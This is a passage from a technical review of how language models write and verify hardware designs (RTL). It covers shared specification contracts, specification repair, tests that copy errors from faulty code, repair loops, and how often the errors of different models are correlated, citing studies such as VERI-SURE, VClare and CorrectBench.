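Several recent systems nevertheless derive the design and its checks from the same source. *Hey AI, Generate Me a Hardware Code!* (Gadde, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed largely at the chipmaker Infineon. A "design lead" agent turns a structured specification into a plan for the circuit's internal organization, and a "formal verification lead" agent turns the same specification into a verification plan. Other agents write the RTL and the assertions, a commercial tool tries to prove the assertions, and engineers step in when the agents get stuck. Gadde and colleagues say that deriving both plans from one specification eliminates any divergence between design intent and verification objectives from the start.

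Their results do not support this. The agents, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote 115 assertions for five small designs, and the formal tool found 52 counterexamples. Engineers had already corrected the RTL, so many of the counterexamples probably came from faulty assertions. A common source evidently does not prevent mistakes that agents make after reading it. The engineers then resolved every counterexample and raised average coverage from 86 to 98 percent. As with the buffer, neither result can reveal a shared misreading, and Gadde and colleagues report no comparison with an outside reference design.

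VERI-SURE, built by Liu, Zhou and Jiang, goes further by giving the design and testbench agents the same interpretation of the prompt. An "Architect" agent condenses the prompt into a design contract, a structured document that specifies the circuit's ports, clock and reset behavior, the delay of each output in clock cycles, corner cases and a test plan. One agent then writes the RTL from the contract, and another writes a self-checking testbench from it. Where the prompt leaves something open, the Architect states an assumption, which both agents must treat as a requirement. For the converter, the contract would set the delay of `dout_valid` to either zero cycles or one.

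If two agents make different guesses about a reset signal, the test fails, and the system may use its repair attempts on RTL that was already acceptable. A contract prevents these spurious mismatches. VERI-SURE solved 93.3 percent of 209 tasks with the contract and 90.4 percent without it, a difference of six tasks.

A contract also removes disagreements that would have revealed a misreading. Suppose the product needs the converter's later cycle. If two authors choose a cycle independently and with equal probability, both choose the wrong one 25 percent of the time, and the test fails 50 percent of the time because they disagree. If one contract sets the cycle for both, it is wrong 50 percent of the time and the test never fails, so false passes double. The increase is smaller if the authors already tend to choose the same cycle. Two separate calls to a model that picks the earlier cycle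 nine times out of ten will both be wrong 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent under a contract.

Liu, Zhou and Jiang checked all 209 contracts and found errors in 12, or 5.7 percent. Most of the errors were functional contradictions, and a few were invented constraints. VERI-SURE still solved nine of these 12 tasks, because the agent that repairs the RTL relied on simulations with the benchmark's official testbench rather than the contract. The other three tasks failed with or without a contract. Since the generated assertions and reference models inherit the contract's errors, VERI-SURE uses them only as hints for repair and accepts a design only if it passes the official testbench.

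A project without such a testbench would have had no comparable protection against the 12 faulty contracts and might well have had more of them. Liu, Zhou and Jiang gave the official testbench as optional context to the Architect and the test-writing agent, partly so that the Architect could check timing details against it. Even so, ten of the 13 remaining genuine failures involved timing, including state machines with ambiguous timing and output pulses in the wrong cycle.

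The best reason to use a contract may be that it lets an engineer see the interpretation. A delay of "0 cycles" in a table is far easier to question than an `assign` statement in finished RTL. However, VERI-SURE checks its contracts only with a program that looks at format and basic consistency, so a contract with the wrong cycle would pass.

### Repairing the specification first

If shared errors begin in the specification, the obvious remedy is to correct it before anyone writes code. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VClare* by damaging good specifications and trying to repair them. They used a model to insert three kinds of defect and checked the results by hand. Some specifications received a contradiction, such as a reset that is synchronous in one passage and asynchronous in another. Others lost the description of an edge case or had precise wording replaced with vague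 wording. The damaged specifications came from VerilogEval's 156 single-module tasks and 53 larger designs with several modules.

Zhao and colleagues then compared two kinds of repair. In text repair, a model looks for up to three pairs of statements that conflict or that together expose a gap. For each pair, an engineer either dismisses it or says which statement to trust, in which case the model edits the other one. In simulation repair, the text stays as it is. The model writes ten designs, a program simulates them on model-written tests, and designs with identical outputs form a group. If there is more than one group, an engineer sees the first test on which the outputs of the two largest groups differ and says which output is right.

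The table gives the percentage of designs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash that passed the original testbenches. A second model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored lower on most measures but showed broadly the same pattern.

| Treatment of the specification | Single-module, all defects | Contradictory | Incomplete | Vague | Multi-module, all defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 81.8 | – | – | – | 35.8 |
| Damaged, no repair | 39.2 | 33.5 | 50.4 | 33.7 | 34.2 |
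| Model rewrites it unaided | 20.8 | 29.8 | 20.3 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Text repair with an engineer | 44.0 | 55.6 | 44.7 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| Largest group of designs, no engineer | 41.6 | 36.3 | 54.2 | 34.2 | 42.4 |
| Simulation repair with an engineer | 47.7 | 43.7 | 58.1 | 41.3 | 49.8 |
| Both repairs | 50.0 | 59.5 | 52.7 | 37.9 | 35.4 |

On the single-module tasks, the defects cut the pass rate by more than half, and the best repair recovered about a quarter of the loss. The larger designs lost little. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to repetition in longer specifications, where one passage can make up for a defect in another. Simulation repair then raised the larger designs' pass rate to 49.8 percent, well above the 35.8 percent for undamaged specifications. Part of that gain must come from removing ordinary coding errors, so it doesn't measure how much of the intended meaning the repair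 recovered.

Text repair worked best on contradictions because the correct statement was still in the text. One damaged specification for a 100-bit rotator, for example, contained an extra clause that required the circuit to load new data and rotate the old data in the same cycle. Only 10 percent of designs passed. The model found the conflict, an engineer chose the original statement, and all ten designs written from the repaired version passed. Text repair made results worse for vague and incomplete specifications. The model could often find the gap but lacked the information to fill it, and it introduced wrong or needless changes. When the model had to rewrite the specification without help, the pass rate fell by nearly half.

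The engineer's answers accounted for most of the gain from simulation repair on single-module tasks. Choosing the largest group automatically added 2.4 percentage points, and the engineer's decisions added another 6.1. But the engineer gets a question only if the designs differ on at least one test. If all ten versions of the converter raise `dout_valid` in cycle 8, they form a single group and the engineer gets no question.

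Clarifying the specification first can therefore remove many contradictions, but it fills other gaps reliably only when the answers come from someone who knows what the product needs. Fixed rules can help with routine matters. Zhang and colleagues have a model check each description for register initialization, reset and enable behavior, and internal consistency, and add what is missing. Such a rule supplies a sensible convention, which may not be what the customer wanted. The grading method in *VeriLadder* shows how hard it is to find omissions by reading the specification alone, since the grader also needs a description of what the finished design does.

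Even a clear specification can be misread, as happened with the pulse detector. For the converter, an architect who was asked could say in seconds whether `dout_valid` should go high in cycle 8 or cycle 9.

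## Checks written with the design in view

A model that has the RTL in its context when it writes the checks can resolve an ambiguity in the specification without asking anyone, by looking at what the circuit already does. In the converter, the line `assign dout_valid = din_valid && n == 7` asserts `dout_valid` in cycle 8, and a check that treats this timing as the requirement will pass even if the customer wanted a different cycle. The check can copy an error from the design in this way even if the authors of the two share no tendency to misread the specification.

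### How the design's error enters the check

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text in its context, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole check is therefore a product, where w₁, w₂ and so on are its tokens:

P(check | context) = P(w₁ | context) · P(w₂ | context, w₁) · P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) · …

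If the context includes the RTL, every factor can depend on the RTL. Suppose the model has written `eighth` and the next symbol is either `|->` for the same cycle or `|=>` for the next one. The word "when" in the specification allows either, but `|->` fits the RTL better, so including the RTL raises its probability. Most published tests pass on the code they accompany, so training favors continuations that agree with the code. Once the model has written `|->`, that symbol is also part of the context, and the rest of the testbench is likely to be consistent with it.

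Asking for a design and then for its tests in the same session has the same effect, because the RTL and any explanation the model gave of it are still in the context. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that programmers worked without contact, so their failures on any one input were independent. Tests that copy from the design lack even that independence.

Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A full adder adds three bits, A, B and a carry from the previous position, and must produce a carry of its own when at least two of them are 1. Their imagined designer joins two terms with "and" instead of "or":

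- Correct carry: (A & B) | (B & Cin) | (A & Cin)
- Faulty carry: (A & B) | ((B & Cin) & (A & Cin))

The last term of the faulty version is 1 only when all three inputs are 1, a case that A & B already covers, so the whole expression reduces to A & B. The adder loses the carry whenever Cin is 1 and exactly one of A and B is 1, and 1 + 0 + 1 comes out as 0. One assertion below follows the faulty RTL and the other follows the definition of addition:

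```systemverilog
always_comb assert (cout == ((a & b) | ((b & cin) & (a & cin))));  // from the RTL
always_comb assert ({cout, sum} == a + b + cin);                   // from the specification
```

The faulty adder satisfies the first assertion for all eight input combinations, so a formal tool will prove that assertion. The same adder violates the second assertion for two of the combinations. A correct adder satisfies the second assertion but violates the first, because the first requires the buggy behavior.

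Mali and Karfa had a model write assertions from the RTL of a four-bit adder with a faulty carry. A formal tool could prove only five of the 14 assertions on the correct design, so an engineer who repaired the carry might have seen the other nine fail. This is a single small circuit, and some of the nine may have been wrong for reasons other than this fault.

### Tests before and after faulty code

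The most direct measurement of copying comes from software. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write Python programs and then tests for them. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 (70B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of which was among the strongest available in 2026.

The tasks came from three public benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which supply a description, a correct program and a set of tests for each task. Every model wrote ten programs per task at a setting that encourages variety. The researchers kept only programs that ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong output. They discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then selected the remaining program for each task that failed the fewest. The faults were therefore fairly subtle mistakes that the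 models had really made.

For each faulty program, a model wrote tests in a fresh session from the description alone, the program alone, or both. It could repair tests that did not compile, but it could not adjust the expected results after a run. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

Showing the faulty program alongside the description lowered detection for every model, by an average of 13.2 percentage points (from 9.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 18.2 for GPT-4.1-mini). Removing the description, so that the models had only the code, lowered detection by only another 1.9 points, and that difference was not statistically significant for any model.

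Tests written with three common prompting strategies detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone, by roughly 13 to 16 points on average. In the first strategy, the model summarized the program in prose before writing tests. In chain-of-thought prompting, it reasoned step by step about the expected behavior, and in chain-of-verification, it wrote the tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. Summaries did worst, which suggests that a prose account of faulty code reproduces the fault. Writing more tests did not make up the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 found more faults with 4,374 tests written from the description alone than with 7,789 written using chain-of-verification.

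The last comparison is closest to everyday practice. Konstantinou and colleagues inserted the faulty program as the model's own earlier reply, kept the whole conversation in the context, and asked for tests. These tests caught about 14 percent of the faults. Tests written from the description in a fresh session, as they would be before any code existed, caught 25 percent. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

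Konstantinou and colleagues regard the tests' expected results as the likely cause of the gap, though they did not grade those results directly. They distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program's output differ from the correct one. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. The other tests triggered faults more often but then accepted the wrong output or expected some other wrong value. Coverage cannot explain the gap, because both kinds of test executed more than 95 percent of the program's lines.

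On MBPP, tests written without the faulty program detected more faults even when the description was poor. Tests from three deliberately weakened versions of each description detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests from the original description together with the faulty program.

Keeping the code out of the context is therefore worth doing, and it takes almost no effort. But most of the faults escaped either way, 75 percent when the model had not seen the code and about 86 percent when it had. This is partly because the researchers selected subtle faults. The model may also have misread a description while programming and then misread it the same way while testing. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

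The tasks in this evidence are all short Python functions. A circuit must also produce its outputs in the right clock cycle, and those outputs often depend on earlier inputs. The figures of 14 and 25 percent are therefore weak evidence of how many RTL bugs a model would catch. But the mechanism does not depend on the programming language, so the effect probably has the same direction in hardware.

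### When the model knows where to look

A model's tests might miss a fault because they don't include an input that triggers it, or because they specify the wrong expected output. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tried to remove the first cause. They used the same five models, added a fourth benchmark and collected 6,066 faults, each exposed by at most a quarter of the available tests. The models wrote large pools of tests, and the researchers selected suites from each pool that matched its coverage or caught as many mutants. On average, these suites triggered between 32 and 39 percent of the faults but detected only 1 or 2 percent.

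Next, the researchers took the inputs that had triggered faults, hid the faulty programs and asked the models to write the expected results from the task descriptions. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, it rose from 1 percent to 28.6 percent. The original suites had triggered 77 percent of the faults there, so the new expected results caught little more than a third of the triggered faults.

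The average gain is uncertain, because only the suites selected with mutants improved. Detection by those selected for line or branch coverage did not change. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this lack of change to the inputs staying the same, but the inputs stayed the same in every suite. The ceiling of about 30 percent is more informative than the average, because it shows that the models usually failed to give the right answer even with a fault-triggering input, an explicit description of the behavior and no faulty code to copy.

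### What a faulty design does to assertions

Hardware results are fewer and less one-sided. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, assembled 83 open-source designs with specifications and mutants. In one task, a model receives the specification and RTL with five inserted bugs, and must write assertions that expose them. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 12 designs and compared the results with two settings in which the model had the correct RTL.

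The faulty RTL led to much better detection than the correct RTL on PRESENT, a small encryption circuit, and it also helped on a Fourier-transform circuit. When the specification and code are both short, a contradiction between them can show where the bug is. The faulty RTL substantially lowered detection on two larger designs, the openMSP430 processor and the xgate coprocessor. Wu and colleagues suggest that faults are harder to locate in a large design, so the model can follow the incorrect behavior instead of the specification.

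That experiment does not show what isolation would have achieved, because neither comparison setting withheld the RTL. The scoring also makes the results look better than they would in a real project. Wu and colleagues count only assertions that a formal tool has proved on the correct design, which excludes any assertion that states a bug as a requirement. A project without a correct design would keep such an assertion, and it would pass.

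Hiding the design from the models was not enough to produce strong assertions either. When six models wrote assertions from the specification only, the assertions that held on the correct design caught between 5 and 12 percent of bugs inserted one at a time, averaged over the 83 designs.

### Assertions before and after the RTL

Most systems let the model see the RTL because an assertion has to name real signals and refer to particular clock cycles, and a specification often gives neither. According to Zheng and colleagues, assertions written before the RTL exists are more independent of its errors but hard to tie to actual signals and cycles, while those written afterwards run easily but may reproduce the errors. A wrong assertion derived from faulty RTL can still be proved against that RTL. Of the 19 assertion-writing systems in their table, 13 work after the RTL exists.

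When Mali and Karfa had a model write 20 assertions from the specification of their adder, four referred to a signal, `tmp`, that did not exist in the RTL. Such mistakes do not always cause an error message. If an assertion applies only when some signal is high, and that signal never goes high, the tool reports the assertion as proven without having tested anything. Mali and Karfa ran two assertion-writing systems on two designs and found that between a fifth and a third of the assertions were empty in this way, which they attribute largely to invented signal names.

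However, taking timing from the RTL is riskier than taking names. A checker can take the name `dout_valid` from the RTL without adopting any of the design's behavior, because the name doesn't specify when the signal should rise. Whether it should rise in cycle 8 or cycle 9 is part of the behavior under test, and the converter's specification is ambiguous on this point. A checker that takes the timing from the RTL therefore does not check it independently.

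A project can give a model the signal names without showing it the design. Mali and Karfa note that designers and verification engineers typically agree on these names before either group starts writing, and a model could work from the same list. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes a system that shows the model some RTL but has rules against taking the required behavior from it. VeriRefine, discussed earlier, writes its tests from the specification alone. The timing still has to come from outside the RTL.

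### Who gives way when design and check disagree

An isolated checker stays isolated only until the first test fails, when someone has to decide whether to edit the design or the check. Human engineers go back to the specification to decide. Many AI systems instead give a model the failure, the code and the simulator's log, and repeat until every test passes. The loop ends when the design and the check agree, even if they agree on the wrong behavior.

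A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that a sentence has one right reading and one wrong one. The design follows the wrong reading with probability p and the check does so independently with probability q, so the two disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. Let s be the probability that an agent free to edit either side corrects the faulty one. Otherwise it changes the correct side to match. The loop always ends in a pass, and

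P(false pass) = pq + (1 − s)(p + q − 2pq)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the first term is 0.02 and the probability of a disagreement is 0.26. An agent that chooses correctly nine times out of ten leaves 4.6 percent false passes, compared with 2 percent if every disagreement went to someone who always chose correctly. An agent that chooses at random leaves 15 percent, which is more than the 10 percent of designs that were wrong before testing, because a wrong check can now lead the agent to make a correct design wrong.

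Forbidding edits to one side does not solve the problem. If the agent may change only the design, every design ends up with the check's reading, and the false-pass rate is q, here 20 percent. If it may change only the check, the rate is p, so verification has achieved nothing.

Systems that revise assertions until they hold come close to that last case. Mali and Karfa compared three systems on a UART, a circuit for serial communication. One of them, SANGAM, feeds the formal tool's reports back to the model. The tool proved 107 of SANGAM's 276 assertions, compared with 29 of 249 and 27 of 253 for the two systems without this feedback.

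Mali and Karfa recommend loops of this kind, but this conflicts with their advice never to use the RTL's behavior as a source for assertions. A counterexample shows what the RTL does, so a model that rewrites an assertion to get rid of one is fitting the assertion to the RTL. This removes bad assertions when the design is correct, but when the design is faulty it can remove the assertions that found the fault.

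### A wrong constant in a testbench

*VHDLSuite* (Shen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) documents a loop that had a good outcome. One model translates both existing Verilog designs and their testbenches into VHDL, another hardware language. A simulator runs each translated design against its translated testbench, and the model receives the error log and tries again.

One of the designs was a 64-bit Johnson counter. Each clock cycle, it shifts its bits one place to the right and fills the empty place on the left with the opposite of the bit that dropped out. Starting from all zeros, it should hold 20 ones followed by 44 zeros after 20 cycles. The translated counter was correct from the first attempt, but the testbench reported four mismatches in 136 samples.

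In the first round of repair, the model removed superfluous waiting steps from the testbench, which left one mismatch. The second round changed only comments. In the third, the model corrected an expected value it had miscalculated when writing the testbench, and all 132 remaining samples passed. The counter's logic stayed the same throughout. With a lower limit on rounds, the system would have discarded a correct design because of a faulty test.

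The model correctly edited the check rather than the design here, but the conditions were favorable. A Johnson counter follows a one-line rule, and making the design match the wrong constant would have required strange extra logic. The model could also consult the original Verilog design and testbench, which a new project would not have. Shen and colleagues suggest calculating expected values with a separate reference process instead of listing constants by hand. They add that this helps little when a design has no concise independent description, as with complex state machines.

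### Repairs that fit only the tests

A repair loop can accept a bad repair even when its testbench is correct, if the testbench tests too little. In *UVLLM*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024) took 331 faulty designs derived from the RTLLM benchmark and compared the share of repaired designs that passed the given tests with the share that independent experts confirmed as properly fixed. For functional errors, the two figures differed by more than 30 percentage points in every repair method they tried except their own, and by more than 40 points for errors in conditions. The repairs behind this gap gave the expected outputs for the tested inputs without restoring the specified behavior. Two of the methods with this gap use no language model, so the problem is not limited to AI.

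UVLLM itself, which used GPT-4-turbo, had a gap of only 1.4 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its more thorough testbench, which generates varied inputs and compares the outputs with a reference model. They also found that about 10 percent of the faulty designs in an earlier system's benchmark passed their testbench without any repair. These results are from 2024, and newer models may write better repairs, but a stronger model can also satisfy a weak test more easily.

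More tests reduce this kind of overfitting only to the extent that their expected results are correct. In UVLLM, a system by Hu and colleagues, a language model writes the reference model from the specification, and the system scores each version of the design by its pass rate. If an edit lowers the score, UVLLM restores the best earlier version and adds the edit to a list of changes to avoid. If the reference model and the design shared a misreading of the specification, a correct repair would lower the score, and UVLLM would undo the repair and add it to the list.

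## Using different models for the design and the checks

Keeping the RTL out of the context stops a model from copying the design's error into the check, but weaknesses from its training still affect both the design and the check. The obvious remedy is to have a different model write the checks. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, which researchers have studied far more for exam questions and software than for hardware.

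### How often models agree on a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. The measure suits verification because a false pass also requires two matching errors.

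When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would probably agree more often than random picks would.

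Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which is known only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer. For two models from different developers, estimated agreement was 60 percent if both had average accuracy and 74 percent if both were one standard deviation above average. Two of the best models from rival companies therefore tend to share more of their wrong answers than two mediocre models from one company. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because accurate models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

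Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. In a chip project, a checking model that made the same mistake as the design model could likewise pass a faulty design.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studied a different task, forecasting, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some correlation would be expected among any forecasters, because events that nobody foresees push all their errors in the same direction.

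### Forty-eight programs from one specification

A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI. They gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent systems (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode), which ran 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed an entry test of 200 random cases. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program.

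Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 produced the 429 coincident failures mentioned earlier, nearly four times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

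The smallest circle that contains a triangle can be much smaller than its circumcircle when the triangle is flat. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that mistakenly uses the circumcircle will return false when it checks whether these points fit inside a circle of radius 6. The output can only be true or false, so two programs with this mistake will return the same wrong value, and comparing their outputs won't reveal it.

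Using a different agent system helped somewhat. Programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 221 pairs (15 percent) from the same system, compared with 87 of 907 pairs (10 percent) from different systems. All 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test were free of failures, so any of them would have exposed the circumcircle mistake in another system's program. But a project could not have known in advance which system to choose. Changing the programming language did not eliminate the mistake, which appeared in all three languages.

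Ron and colleagues also combined the programs into all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a vote on the outputs within each group. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They present this drop as strong evidence for N-version programming with AI agents.

Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 56 percent of the average of 387 failures per program across all 48 programs. The other 47 failed on 173 inputs on average. When the bad program is grouped with two others, those two are usually right and outvote it.

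Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, which is also the number of coincident failures within each of the three languages. The published averages are almost exactly what we would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three would then have a 31 percent chance of containing at least two of these programs and giving the wrong answer on all 419 inputs, which produces an average of 131 failures. If this explanation is right, voting cuts the average from 173 failures to between 120 and 140 once the outlier is removed, a reduction of 20 to 30 percent instead of 66 percent.

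The same explanation can be used to estimate how often verification would miss the shared mistake. If one of the 18 programs were the design and its reference model were picked at random from the other 47, comparing the two would miss the mistake 36 percent of the time (17 out of 47). This estimate is based on one specification and one dominant mistake, and it could be very different for another specification.

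### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

In a study of many more tasks, Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Each model wrote five programs per language with each of three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

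Their statistic starts from the expected number of shared failures introduced earlier, F₁F₂/T, where two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests. If O is the number of tests that both actually fail, then

Z = (O − F₁F₂/T) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

The denominator is the standard deviation of O under independence. Suppose one program fails three of ten tests, and another fails the same three and one more. The expected overlap is 1.2, the standard deviation is 0.75, and Z is 2.4.

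On ordinary tests, Z averaged 2.04, and in about two-thirds of the pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance predicts. With ten tests, Z reaches its maximum of 3 when both programs fail exactly the same tests, so 2.04 indicates a strong association. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, Z averaged 3.39. Part of this increase occurred because each problem had about twenty edge cases, which raises the maximum to about 4.4.

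Nogueira and colleagues then had groups of three or five programs vote. They divided the actual gain in reliability by the gain expected if the programs failed independently, so 1 means voting gave the full benefit and 0 means it gave none.

| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
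| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using five programs raised the proportion of fully solved problems from 0.88 to 0.91, but it would have risen to about 0.95 if the programs had been independent. Changing the model made by far the largest difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. This suggests that "designer" and "verifier" agents that differ only in their instructions would have little independence, though such agents also do different jobs, whereas these programs all did the same one.

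The choice of model pair also matters. Groups drawn from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures and achieved 0.59 of the independent gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination beat the best single model. Groups drawn from the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97 percent of the problems, compared with 98 percent for GPT-OSS alone.

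That last result matters less in verification than in voting. In a vote, two weak programs can override a strong one. In a testbench, a disagreement sends an engineer back to the specification, so a weaker model can still be useful as a checker if it differs enough from the design model to make up for its own mistakes. Suppose a design has an error with probability 0.1, and a check by the same model misses that error with probability 0.1, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two. The formula for false passes gives 6.4 percent. If a check by another model misses the error with probability 0.2, switching to that model reduces false passes only if the correlation is below 0.37.

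The two studies disagree about strong models. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of others. The studies used different tasks and measures, and the twelve models Nogueira and colleagues tested did not include the largest available. They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand, and their findings suggest that strong models overlapped less because they avoided simple faults that weak models shared. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time because they used a slow algorithm. Neither study shows what the best models of late 2026 would do when writing RTL.

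The inspection also found one problem on which 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from the same misconception. This variety gives a false impression of diversity in a voting system, but it can be useful in a testbench, because two authors with the same misconception may still produce different wrong outputs and so reveal it.

### Persistent failures in RTL

The best evidence about model diversity in hardware design comes from an NVIDIA study, *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 17 models ten attempts at each of VerilogEval's 156 exercises. The best model solved 148 exercises at least once, and all 17 together solved 150. The researchers conclude that most persistent failures are specific to particular models and that model diversity could nearly eliminate functional errors.

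Other models could have corrected many of the weaker models' failures, and one of those weaker models left 111 exercises unsolved. The best model never solved eight exercises. The other 16 models all failed on six of those too, so together they could have corrected only two of its persistent failures. A project that already uses the strongest model for its RTL therefore has much less to gain from a second model than the total of 150 suggests.

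Some of these six failures may be due to the exercises, which Liu and colleagues describe as involving complex timing or non-standard specifications. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) corrected inconsistencies in the specifications of a newer version of VerilogEval and let models test and revise their work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then solved 99.4 percent of the exercises.

The NVIDIA results also show the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. State machines and other circuits with memory were hard for every model family, while arithmetic and wiring were easy. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average pass rate, at 90.8 percent, but its rate was only 71.7 percent on sequential logic, the category that includes edge detectors and clock dividers. A second model family is therefore likely to be weak on the same kinds of circuit. Pass rates for RTL don't show whether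 it would also make the same errors on them.

### Voting among samples from one model

Several hardware design systems try to get diversity from a single model by sampling it many times. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) reviews two that choose among RTL designs. VRank simulates many candidates on the same inputs, groups those with identical outputs and favors the largest group. It improved the functional correctness of designs for VerilogEval by 10.5 percent. VFocus first discards candidates whose reasoning was unusually short or long, and it improved on VRank's method by another 16.3 percent. Both methods remove occasional errors, but if the model misreads a sentence in the specification more often than not, the largest group will probably contain the misreading.

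Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CorrectBench*, apply the same idea to testbenches. As mentioned earlier, their system runs a model-written testbench on several model-written RTL designs and tabulates the results by design and test scenario. It uses 20 designs, and two rules turn the table into a verdict:

- If at least 70 percent of the designs fail a scenario, the testbench is probably wrong there.
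- If more than 25 percent of the designs pass every scenario, the system accepts the testbench regardless of the first rule.

The system sends a rejected testbench back to the model with a list of the suspect scenarios. After three failed corrections, it starts again with a new testbench, and after ten restarts it stops and keeps the latest one.

Qiu and colleagues tested the rules on 1,560 testbenches of known quality, and the rules gave the right verdict for 88.85 percent. They then measured how often the complete system produced acceptable testbenches. To count as acceptable, a testbench had to pass the correct design and agree with a trusted testbench on at least eight of ten mutants. With GPT-4o, the system succeeded on 70 percent of 156 tasks, compared with 52 percent for its predecessor, AutoBench, and 33 percent for the model alone. For circuits with memory, the figures were 55, 34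 and 11 percent.

The method assumes that the designs' errors are more or less random. Applying its rules to the FIFO buffer shows what happens when the errors are not random. Suppose some of the 20 designs drop the new byte when a read and a write reach a full buffer at the same time. Suppose also that the designs have no other errors and that one scenario tests this case.

| Designs that drop the byte | Correct testbench | Testbench with the same misreading |
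|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 6 to 14 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 15 to 20 | Rejected | Accepted |

The second rule can accept a faulty testbench even when only a minority of the designs share its misreading. If six of the 20 designs share it, 30 percent pass every scenario, which is enough for the rule to accept the testbench. If a model made this mistake in 37.5 percent of its designs, the rate of the circumcircle error under the explanation above, at least six of 20 designs would contain it about 82 percent of the time.

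If 15 or more of the 20 designs share a bug, the method rejects the correct testbench and asks the model to correct the one scenario that would have exposed the bug. Using several model families to generate the designs would make it less likely that so many share a bug. Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, but they ran the system on one model at a time.

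ConfiBench, a successor to CorrectBench, excludes low-confidence scenarios and combines several testbenches. According to Xu and colleagues, this raised the proportion of acceptable testbenches from 70.13 to 72.22 percent. Zheng and colleagues consider such methods useful while the output of individual models remains unstable. But if a model misreads the specification the same way each time, the repeated error raises the confidence score.

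### Describing the circuit at another level

Another way to separate a design from its check is to write the two in different terms, as Lam advised human verifiers to do. *Faver* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has one model write the RTL from the specification and then rewrite the specification as a description of what the circuit computes. If the circuit uses multipliers and adders to perform a convolution, a standard image-processing operation, the new description specifies only the convolution. The model then writes a Python reference model and a set of tests from that description.

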